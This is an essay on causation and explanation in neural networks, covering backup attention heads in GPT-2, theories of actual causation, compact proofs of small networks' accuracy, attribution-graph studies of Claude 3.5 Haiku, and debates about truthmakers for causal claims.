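Both models give the same scores under every combination of removals. They differ in the last row because B's original value is 0 in one model and 3 in the other. To tell them apart, the researcher therefore has to check B's value in the normal run or hold B at that value.

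Backups are easier to find than overdetermining causes, because researchers can remove a known component and see which other components' effects grow. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. This ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking the heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%.

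According to Mueller, nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. The contributions of similar components usually add up, so removing one lowers the score at least a little.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that acted or to the layers that would have replaced it, and suggest that theories of actual causation might help. These theories ask what caused a particular event, which puts them on the top rung of Pearl's ladder. Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, developed the best-known one. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies Halpern's 2015 version to neural networks. On this version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

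1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Let the outcome be that "Mary" scores higher than "John". In the backup model, let W be head B, whose actual value is 0. Removing A while holding B at 0 lowers the score for "Mary" to 0, so A is a cause. B's value of 0 is not a cause, because "Mary" would still have scored higher than "John" if B had added 3.

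The definition also correctly implies that the boulder didn't cause the hiker's survival. Without the boulder, the hiker survives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed. Similarly, removing A didn't cause the damaged model to be right, because if A had been there, "Mary" would have won whether B was at 0 or 3.

If both heads put out 3 and the score is the larger value, the score is overdetermined, and removing A makes no difference while B stays at 3. The definition therefore counts A and B together as the cause and each head as only part of it. Halpern and Pearl's original definition allowed W to take values it didn't actually have, so a researcher could hold B at 0, remove A and count A as a cause by itself. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later rivals. One defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that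 suffices for the outcome, which would also make each head a cause.

### A switch or a counterweight

The toy example assumes that B switches on when A is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that self-repair usually works this way. They point out that removing A completely tests only one level of A. Suppose B is instead a counterweight that adds 3 minus whatever A adds. It adds 0 when A adds 3, and 3 when A adds 0, as a switch would. But if a researcher turns A down halfway, to 1.5, the counterweight adds 1.5, while a switch that responds only to a missing A adds nothing.

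They tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried a little over half of the verdict. The researchers turned these neurons' signal down in steps and measured what later components contributed. They describe a component's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the signal points to the opposite verdict. The constant "own" is what the component contributes at λ = 0. A negative γ means that it works against the signal. They fitted each line to λ = 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the half steps. The median error was about 9% of the range over which a component's contribution varied. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes that were reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

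In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted a line, and all seven worked against the signal. On this account, the heads were already opposing the signal in the normal run, and ablation only released them. This is good evidence that these seven respond gradually over the tested range, but it doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in ordinary runs of five of seven model families, so opposition without ablation is common. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backups.

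Which parts count as causes in the toy example also depends on how we divide the network. We can split B into a part that always adds 3 and a counterweight that subtracts whatever A adds. The score in the normal run is then 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. Removing A while holding the other parts fixed still brings the score to 0, so A is still a cause. But removing the constant part also brings it to 0, so that part is a cause too, even though B was not a cause when we treated it as a single head with a value of 0.

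### Whether the choice adds anything

Holding B at its original value gives the answer most people expect, that A produced the score. One might suspect that this method assumes a substantive notion of cause. Perhaps we hold B at 0 because we already think that A, and not B, produced the score.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, gives some support to this suspicion. His definitions of preemption and overdetermination leave a gap that a theory of causation has to fill, so people with different theories may classify the same case differently. Calling B "preempted" therefore requires a theory of causation, but predicting what the model will do does not. The last row of the table requires only B's activation in the normal run and the result of an intervention.

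A complete list for the toy model would give the value of every head and the score under every possible setting of A and B, and would mark the settings that occurred in the normal run. Halpern's definition and the original definition are both rules for identifying causes from this list, but they use different lines of it. In the overdetermined model, they give different answers about whether A alone is a cause. Since the list is the same for both definitions and already covers every setting, no further experiment on the network could resolve the difference.

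People test definitions of causation against their judgements about examples. *What caused what?* (2017) quotes Halpern and Pearl as saying that the best way to judge a definition is its intuitive appeal and "how well it deals with examples". The paper also notes that people's judgements about causes depend on what is normal and who is morally at fault. In a well-known example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The drinker survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the bottle breaks if Suzy throws or if Billy throws. In each case both conditions hold. Yet many people who would call each throw a cause would not say that the antidote caused the drinker to survive.

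The list therefore doesn't contain everything that people mean by "cause". In the bodyguard example, it leaves out their expectation that coffee is not poisoned. A deflationist can easily accept this, because the expectation is a fact about people and not a further relation between the antidote and the survival.

A realist about production would disagree, holding that A's 3 really passed into the output and that holding B fixed is useful because it reveals which process took place. Mueller considers the transfer theory from the gardener example and asks what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer such as GPT-2. A's contribution is a term in the sum that forms the score, but numbers in a network are not conserved, since a later layer can multiply a contribution by ten or cancel it. Electric charge in the chip would not distinguish a head that adds 3 from one that adds 0, because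 the chip stores and moves both numbers.

Nobody could write out the complete list of interventions and their results for GPT-2, because its 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, even with only one replacement value per head. But the weights determine every entry, so a researcher can compute the ones she needs. To explain why the model produced "Mary", she can say that the name movers copied the name into the output, and that other heads would have made up for most of the loss if they had not. Both statements combine interventional claims with a record of the actual run. If she reported only that removing the name movers lowers the score by 5%, her readers would not learn that those heads copied the name. Reporting the copying alone would leave out the backup heads.

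## A small network explained by a proof

The account of how GPT-2 finds "Mary" rests on interventions tested on samples of sentences. If a network is small enough, researchers can instead use an account of how it works to prove that it gives the right answer for at least a certain share of all possible inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that returns the largest of four numbers. The proofs are calculations on the network's weights and don't require changing anything in a running model, so it is not obvious that the explanations behind them cite causes.

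### The largest of four numbers

The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences of four. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on this task, each with one layer and one attention head. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

The head gives each number in the sequence a score, turns the scores into shares of attention, and copies each number to the output in proportion to its share. The score rises by about 1.236 when the number rises by 1, and the share is proportional to the exponential of the score. So 42 gets about e^1.236 = 3.44 times as much attention as 41. In the sequence 41, 42, 41, 41, the 42 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3) = 53% of the attention, more than the three 41s together.

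Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for every network of this design, a certain calculation on the network's weights never gives a number higher than the network's accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one network. If the result is 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of sequences. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation measures the length of the proof.

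The longest proof consists of running the network on every sequence and counting the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head takes an average. Consider the sequence 41, 42, 7, 5. The 41 and the 7 both draw attention away from 42, but a mixture of the two cannot do more harm than the worse one alone. Gross and colleagues prove that the network gets this sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These sequences end in 5, have 42 as their largest number, and contain at most one other number from the original, as in 41, 42, 41, 5. So the proof needs to cover only combinations of three numbers, at most 64³ (about 262,000).

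Still shorter proofs take the worst case for each part of the network separately. This saves time but can greatly underestimate the network's accuracy. Suppose that the right answer's lead over its nearest rival is the sum of two parts, which are 5 and −3 for half of the sequences and −3 and 5 for the rest. The lead is always 2, so the network is always right. But adding the lowest values of the two parts guarantees only a lead of at least −6, which doesn't prove that the network is right on any sequence. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting one part into a small remainder and an average that varies with the other part. They add this average to the other part before finding the worst case. In one type of proof, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

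| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Take worst cases separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also reduce the attention scores to their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column shows how many numbers someone still needs to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions. Someone who assumes nothing needs 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers in total.

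Proofs that use more understanding of the network are shorter but guarantee less, which seems to count against the idea that a good guarantee is a sign of a good explanation. Gross and colleagues reply that this comparison mixes different types of proof. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. For example, one type assumes that a number's attention score depends only on its size. Differences in how closely the networks met this assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

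Compared with running every sequence, the proof saves more computation as the input gets longer. For a network that finds the largest of twenty numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The proof from combinations of three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

### Two explanations of the same network

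*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks it studies combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and given two of them, x and y, the network should return xy, the single rearrangement with the same effect as applying both.

Earlier researchers had explained such networks by observing that each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements alike. Wu and colleagues also found that in many of the networks, the score for a candidate answer z depends approximately only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. When z is the right answer, this expression is the rearrangement that leaves everything in place. An idealised network with exactly this property therefore gives the right answer the same lead for all 14,400 pairs of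 inputs, so a single run is enough to find it.

The real network differs slightly from the idealised one, so the proof also puts a limit on the difference. For example, if the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the difference can reduce this lead by at most 4, the real network must be right too. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs whose lead is larger than the largest possible reduction.

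Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and the researchers found on inspection that many of these did not fit the explanation. For the 55 networks that did fit, it guaranteed 91.7% accuracy on average. The earlier explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

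Researchers had supported the earlier explanation by altering the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the effects pointed in the same direction. Interventions like those in the previous cases can refute an explanation that predicts a different result, but several explanations may predict the same one. A good guarantee supports an explanation more strongly because it covers all inputs. But a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, since someone may have turned a good explanation into a clumsy proof.

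### Larger networks

The worst-case method runs into trouble when a network has many layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows why, in an outline of how to construct proofs automatically. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers in terms of one shared set of features. Let εₗ be the largest possible difference between the real activations in layer l and the crosscoder's description of them. Then

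εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + eₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and eₗ is the new error in that layer. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.1, the limit after ten layers would be 102.3. The actual errors might largely cancel, but the proof can't assume this without an explanation of why they do. The paper obtains informative bounds for single layers of small language models but not for a whole model. Gross and colleagues had the same problem even with one layer when they simplified several of its weight matrices separately. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to accumulate.

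Other recent work proves more limited claims. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in image classifiers that match the whole network for every input in a region, not only for a sample. Their method can certify that, for every input z within a small distance of a given image,

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ.

They report that circuits found by sampling can stop matching the network after minute changes to the image.

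Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine the simplified networks that researchers use to read features from language models. They prove limits on how much a layer and its simplified version can differ over a region of activations that covers paraphrases of a sentence. In GPT-2, the differences are larger in later layers. Retraining one simplified version lowered its limit by about 90%, but the proof could still guarantee that only two or three of its 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 under paraphrase, leaving the rest unproven. Part of the reason is that GPT-2 itself changes its prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases. These guarantees concern how accurately the simplified version describes the layer, whereas those for the four-number task also show that the network gives the right answers.

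### Explanation as derivation

The proofs resemble Hempel's derivations of events from laws and circumstances. In 1948, he and the philosopher Paul Oppenheim required the statements in such a derivation to be true and empirically testable, and to include at least one general law that the derivation needs. Gross and colleagues similarly deduce a particular network's accuracy from a general theorem and that network's weights.

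The theorem is not a law of nature, however, and no experiment could refute it. To deduce what a computer will display, one also needs the premise that its chip does the arithmetic correctly. That premise is not trivial, because chips round their results. Gross and colleagues deal with rounding in a separate part of their proof, and Wu and colleagues leave it out.

A more serious problem for Hempel and Oppenheim is that deductions can run in the wrong direction. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. Someone who knows the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines can deduce the length of the shadow. She can deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow just as easily, but only the first deduction is an explanation.

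The same thing happens in a network that computes y = 2x + 1. We can validly use this equation to deduce y = 7 from x = 3, or x = 3 from y = 7, but the output 7 does not explain why somebody entered 3. If a researcher changes the input from 3 to 4, the output becomes 9, but if she instead overwrites the output with 9, the input is still 3.

The problem also arises for large language models. A model's output does not usually determine its input, but its activations generally do. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about the design and training, two different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last token. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. They also recover the exact prompt from a single layer's activations at every position. Their method tries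 tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the right activations, then moves to the second position, and so on. The prompt can therefore be deduced from the activations in practice, but the deduction does not explain why the user wrote the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same task, calls computing the activations from the text the forward direction and recovering the text its inverse.

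Someone who wants the network to return 7 may solve the equation and enter 3. The aim she had before the run explains her choice. The output can seem to explain the input in such cases, but she would still have entered 3 if a faulty chip had returned 8.

### What a complete trace leaves out

A record of every multiplication and addition in a run is a flawless deduction of the output from the input and the weights, and it goes in the right direction. But it explains little, partly because it does not distinguish the steps that matter from those that do not. The four-number network has a component that adjusts attention according to a number's position in the sequence. When Gross and colleagues set this component to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. Nobody could tell from the record of a single run that the component is dispensable.

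Adding more traces does little to explain the output. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) denies that running a small network on all its inputs is an "insight-rich explanation". A compact proof contains information that the traces lack, such as which differences between inputs do not affect the answer, and why. It also covers sequences that nobody has run.

Being short does not by itself make a proof a good explanation, though. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a compressed file does not generally give more understanding than the original. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to test explanations that researchers have found by other methods, which seems the right way to use them. Gross and colleagues say their proofs brought no qualitatively new insights.

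McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, requires an explanation to use a suitable vocabulary as well as to be simple. In automated reasoning, if A implies B, an interpolant is a statement I such that A implies I, I implies B, and I uses only terms that A and B share. McMillan adapts the idea to a network that recognises handwritten digits, replacing implication with high probability and looking for conditions on units in a middle layer. About three conditions were usually enough to explain why the network classified an image as 7, although the layer had 4,732 units. When images met such conditions, the network classified 98% of them as 7.

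These conditions are easy to read, but a unit, like the barometer, may predict the output without affecting it. McMillan chooses units that are "causally intermediate" between input and output, which gives the explanation a direction that the probabilities do not supply. The output may still not depend on those particular units.

### Can part of a function be a cause?

No explanation of a network could be causal, according to one argument, because a network is a function. Functions are abstract, like numbers, so they have no location and never change, and such things cannot make anything happen. The parts of a network would therefore cause nothing, and an attention head would no more cause an output than the 2 in y = 2x + 1 causes y to be odd. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* accepts the first step, describing networks as mathematical objects, but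 still calls for causal explanations of them.

The best reply is that the word "network" refers both to a function and to the machine that computes it. When a computer runs the four-number network, its chip stores each activation as an electrical state, and later states depend on earlier ones. A researcher who overwrites an activation physically changes that run without changing the function.

Different chips store the number 3 in different ways, but if they work properly, overwriting an activation with 3 has the same effect on the output of each. The output therefore depends on whether the chip stores 3, however it does so. This answers the objection that the causes are the voltages and not the number. Similarly, people say that a thermostat switched off because the room reached 20 degrees, whatever each molecule in the room was doing.

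Some parts of the proofs do not correspond to any single event in a run. Gross and colleagues multiply several weight matrices to get a 64-by-64 table of attention scores, with one score for each possible pair of the sequence's last number and another number in it. The running network computes only the scores for the numbers it receives, never the whole table. The table is not a cause of anything, but each entry is an interventional claim about the chip running the network. It gives what the score would be, apart from small effects of position, if the sequence contained those two numbers.

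*Evaluating Explanations* claims that researchers generally need causal-mechanistic explanations to obtain informative bounds. The calculations use only facts about weights, so the theorems contain no causal terms, but they have consequences for interventions. Gross and colleagues describe their method as an ablation in which the parts that an explanation omits take the most harmful values possible. Hadad and colleagues go further and certify circuits for every value that the rest of the network could take on any input in a region. Assuming the chip works correctly, such a theorem implies the results of infinitely many interventions that nobody has carried out.

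### Explanations without causes

Even if a network's runs have causes, the explanation of its accuracy might not be causal. Philosophers have long discussed explanations of physical facts that seem to depend on mathematics. In a well-known example from Marc Lange, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange holds that this explanation is not causal because it shows that her failure was necessary in a stronger sense than any law of nature provides.

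The proof about rearrangements has a similar form. Because the idealised network is symmetric, if it gives the right answer for one pair, it must do so for all 14,400, on any hardware that computes it correctly. This explains why the network is equally accurate on every pair, but it would be odd to call the symmetry an event that caused this.

Lange's account has a reversal problem like the flagpole's. Craver and Mark Povich point out that if a mother did divide her strawberries equally among three children, the same arithmetic implies that she did not have 23. Yet her success does not explain why she did not have 23. Lange replies that the numbers of strawberries and children are part of the task in the original question, while in the reversed question the successful division is not part of what it is to have a certain number of strawberries. This gives the right verdict, but it makes the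 direction of explanation depend on what we take for granted when we ask the question. Applying the reply to y = 2x + 1 would require a reason why the input is part of the task and the output is not.

Other philosophers, including Woodward and Alexander Reutlinger, have extended what-if questions to non-causal explanations. The mother could have divided 24 strawberries equally, so her failure depends on how many she had. On this approach, causal and mathematical explanations both describe how one thing depends on another, and an explanation is causal when an intervention could in principle bring about the change.

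This works well for many questions about networks. If the attention scores fell as the numbers got larger, instead of rising, the head would mostly copy the smallest number. Anyone can work this out on paper, and it helps explain why the network returns the largest number. The approach is harder to apply to pure mathematics, because nobody knows what would be true if 23 were divisible by 3. On the usual theories of counterfactual conditionals, every statement about what would follow from an impossibility is trivially true.

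The what-if approach also needs something to rule out backward dependence. With the equation y = 2x + 1 held fixed, if the output had been 9, the input would have been 4. An interventionist excludes this dependence by asking what happens when somebody sets the output to 9. Without interventions, something else must determine the direction of dependence.

One possible source of direction is the order of calculation. If we read y = 2x + 1 as an instruction to compute y from x, replacing it with y = 9 does not change x. Pearl treats equations this way, and someone can follow the rule on paper without a computer or any view about causation. In this limited sense, direction does not require causation. But the equation alone does not fix the order, since we could also write x = (y − 1)/2 and compute x from y. To explain what a particular machine did, we have to choose the order it followed, and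 that order is a fact about which of its states would change if we altered others.

Some image models, called normalising flows, make the choice unavoidable because they are designed to run both ways. The model can turn an image into a list of random-looking numbers, or such a list into an image. The weights and the pairs of images and lists are the same in both directions, but whichever one the model starts from explains the other. A researcher who did not know the direction of a run could find out by overwriting an activation halfway through and seeing whether the image or the list changed.

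## Dallas, Texas, Austin: what makes an explanation true

Explaining a model's run involves claims about what would have changed if someone had altered one of its states, but in most runs nobody does. Some philosophers think something in the world must still make the explanation true. A case from a commercial language model tests this demand well, because the explanation is one short sentence and researchers have published the experiments behind it.

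In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a similar sentence from its training data, or by finding the state and then its capital. The researchers report that it finds the state first, although there is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

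### A substitute network

Besides attention heads, language models such as Claude have blocks of neurons, which process the information at each position in the text. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so a list of the active ones would explain little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the neurons (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Its units, called features, are each active on only a few inputs, and many correspond to something people can name, such as Texas. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

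This second network is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitation of that layer's neurons and of all later ones. If aₖ is the list of feature activations in layer k, the imitation of the neurons' output in layer l is

ŷₗ = Σ Wₖₗ aₖ,

where the sum runs over all layers k up to l, and the weights Wₖₗ come from training. The training reduces the squared difference between ŷₗ and the neurons' real output yₗ, and also penalises active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could use thousands of features at once and would be no easier to read than the neurons.

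When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, the imitation and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they add an error term eₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ to each layer to make up the difference between the imitation and the original. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model, unlike a full replacement model, which uses the imitation alone. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, at their values in the original run.

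With these adjustments, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Nobody can interpret the error terms or trace them further back.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the substitute at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. An arrow from node s to node t has the weight

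A = aₛ wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is how strongly each unit of that activity pushes t up or down. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose that features for Texas contribute 4 to a feature that promotes "Austin", features for saying a capital contribute 3, features for Dallas contribute 1 and an error term contributes 2. The total is 10, and the graph can explain 8 of it.

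Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then label each remaining feature by looking at texts on which it is active, and group similar features by hand.

### Swapping Texas for California

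In the Dallas graph, the "Texas" group contains features for several kinds of text about the state, including one for its law and government, but none specific to Dallas or Austin. Features for "Dallas" activate this group, and features for the word "capital" activate another group, which promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups promote "Austin", both directly and through features for saying "Austin". An arrow also leads from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

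Since the graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to −2 times their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and Claude then favoured the capitals of other states, mainly Albany and Sacramento.

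They also replaced one state with another. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" activates features for California. The researchers went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports five such swaps:

| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Claude's top answer | Probability |
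|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The Texas features could have been like the barometer, a reliable sign of the answer with no influence on it. If so, replacing them would have left "Austin" in place. Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, the swaps are also a more demanding test than suppression, because the researchers could predict which new answer should appear.

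The strengths in the table are a reason for some caution, because features at eight times their normal activity may affect the output in ways they never do in an ordinary run. "Sacramento" and "Atlanta" are therefore better evidence than "Beijing". Ameisen and colleagues also explain that they usually tried their interventions at several layers and kept the layer with the largest effect. This makes the size of an effect hard to interpret, but it would not by itself explain why California features favor "Sacramento".

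### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. The graphs work poorly on long prompts and on prompts about obscure things, where error terms dominate. They also leave out how the model determines where to attend. When Claude answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter from the option containing 1945, but not how it identified that option as correct.

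A graph can also be wrong about the original model. In one experiment, the graph predicted that activating a feature for unknown names would make Claude decline to answer, but activating it did not have that effect. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for those many layers later.

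Outside researchers can build and test such graphs with an open-source program, *circuit-tracer*. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a small artificial network whose workings are known to show that a transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of direct connections. The penalty on active features can encourage this. Suppose a network computes T = D in a middle layer and A = T in a late layer. A transcoder can reproduce both results with one feature for D that writes to both layers, so it needs one active feature instead of two. In its graph, D leads straight to A. According to the graph, setting T to 0 would leave A unchanged, but doing so in the original network makes A 0 too.

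This tendency hides intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to have invented the one for Texas. The direct arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is more doubtful, because it may be a two-step path that the transcoder has shortened. The paper offers only preliminary evidence of the problem in real language models, and the swaps do not show whether Claude has a direct path. "Austin" stopped being the top answer even though the Dallas features stayed active, but the doubled California features might have outweighed a real direct path.

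### What "true" leaves out

The result can be summarized as "The model output Austin because it had computed Texas," where "computed Texas" is shorthand for the Texas features being active. This explanation is probably true, at least if it allows that other things also contributed.

A deflationist about truth thinks that the following schema tells us nearly everything about the word "true":

"p" is true if and only if p.

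On the deflationary view of truth, "Claude said Austin because it had computed Texas" is true if and only if Claude said Austin because it had computed Texas. The right-hand side no longer contains "true", but it still contains "because", so someone can accept this view and still think that "because" reports a substantive causal relation. A deflationist about "because" needs a separate argument.

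The schema also leaves out the direction of explanation. The sentence "snow is white" is true because snow is white, not the other way around. Truthmaker theorists take this to show that truths depend on the world. In *Deflating Deflationary Truthmaking*, Asay and Baron set two minimal requirements for such dependence. Each truth must depend on some feature of the world, Q, and it must be impossible to have Q without that truth.

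The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks. If Suzy is wise, Suzy and the property of wisdom cannot together be the truthmaker for "Suzy is wise", because both could exist if Suzy were foolish and somebody else were wise. The philosopher David Armstrong therefore proposed states of affairs as truthmakers, such as Suzy's being wise.

Like Suzy and wisdom, the Texas features and the answer "Austin" can both be present without being connected. A model could have active Texas features that have no influence, and produce "Austin" entirely from a memorised sentence. It would then be false that the model gave the answer because it had computed Texas. So whatever makes this explanation true of Claude must include some connection between the features and the answer.

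### Three readings of "because"

On the truthmaker reading, this connection exists in the world in addition to the two events. It may be a state of affairs in which one event causes the other, or a law or power that links them. The sentence is true because this connection exists.

On the connective reading, "because" joins two sentences without naming a relation between things. Asay and Baron find this idea in the work of Joseph Melia and Benjamin Schnieder, who want to keep talk of truthmaking without truthmakers. Melia compares "makes true" with connectives such as "and", which we can use without supposing that they name relations in the world. Schnieder thinks that when we say something makes a sentence true, we usually just mean that the sentence is true because things are as the sentence describes them. Both are writing about what makes sentences true, so applying their idea to claims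 that one event inside a computer happened because another did is a further step.

The comparison with "and" helps only up to a point. A sentence with "and" is true whenever both of its parts are, but the Dallas sentence would be false of the model that memorised the answer, even though both of its parts would be true. The connective reading describes what "because" does not do, but we still need an account of when sentences containing "because" are true.

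The interventional reading supplies such an account by treating the Dallas sentence as a summary of the run and of what interventions on it would show: the Texas features were active, the answer was "Austin", and replacing the features with those of another state would have changed the answer to that state's capital. The summary leaves open what the connection consists in. If the model had backups like those in GPT-2, the summary would also have to specify which other parts stay fixed. A philosopher can accept this reading of what the sentence conveys along with the connective reading, which is about the grammar of a word.

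### Does something have to do the explaining?

Blum, in *Connectives, prenectives and dishonoured cheques of metaphysical explanation*, criticises the philosopher Kevin Mulligan's suggestion that sentences with "because" may be basic, with no real relations behind them. Blum accepts that connectives such as "because" are often convenient but denies that they reveal what the world is fundamentally like. Blum holds that there is no explanation "without accepting something doing the explaining".

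In the Dallas case, everyone accepts that the Texas features do the explaining. Researchers can measure them, suppress them and replace them with others. The connective reading leaves out a further item, the relation between the features and the answer. Blum wants that relation too, but the slogan alone does not establish it, because an explanation could need something that does the explaining without also needing a relation that makes it true.

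Blum points out that if two people both believe that it is raining, there is something that they both believe, and anyone who denies that belief relates people to propositions has to make sense of this "something". Similarly, if Claude gives two different answers because it has computed Texas, there is something that explains both. The connective reading can handle this example easily, because the "something" can be the activity of the Texas features. It would have more trouble with a claim such as "the same kind of dependence holds in both runs", which seems to be about the connection itself. On the interventional reading, that claim could mean that corresponding swaps would have corresponding results.

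Asay and Baron argue that a deflated "because" faces a dilemma. If it reports something in the world, they see no difference between that and the relation that truthmaker theorists believe in. If it reports only how people infer one thing from another, then nothing would be so because of anything else in a world without people, which is hard to believe. If everyone vanished while Claude was answering a queue of stored prompts, the Texas features would still affect its answers.

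The interventional reading avoids this result, since what happens when activations change does not depend on what anyone knows. It therefore belongs on the worldly side of the dilemma. Asay and Baron would conclude that it needs a relation, because standard theories treat dependence as a relation between entities. But they allow that someone might develop a different account of dependence, and complain that deflationists have not done so. Interventionists do have an account of how Claude's answer depends on the model's features, which is the only kind of dependence the Dallas sentence requires. It is much less clear whether their account can also cover the dependence of truth on the world, since nobody can intervene on whether snow is white while holding fixed everything that makes it white.

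Asay and Baron can still ask what makes the claims about interventions true. Nobody suppressed the Texas features in the run the sentence is about. If a truth about Suzy needs something in the world to make it true, a truth about what Claude would have answered presumably does too.

### The weights and the chip

As with BERT and GPT-2, the weights and the program's arithmetic determine the result of every rerun, whether or not anyone carries it out. If substituting the California values gives "Sacramento", it seems unnecessary to appeal to powers or other possible worlds to say what makes that true.

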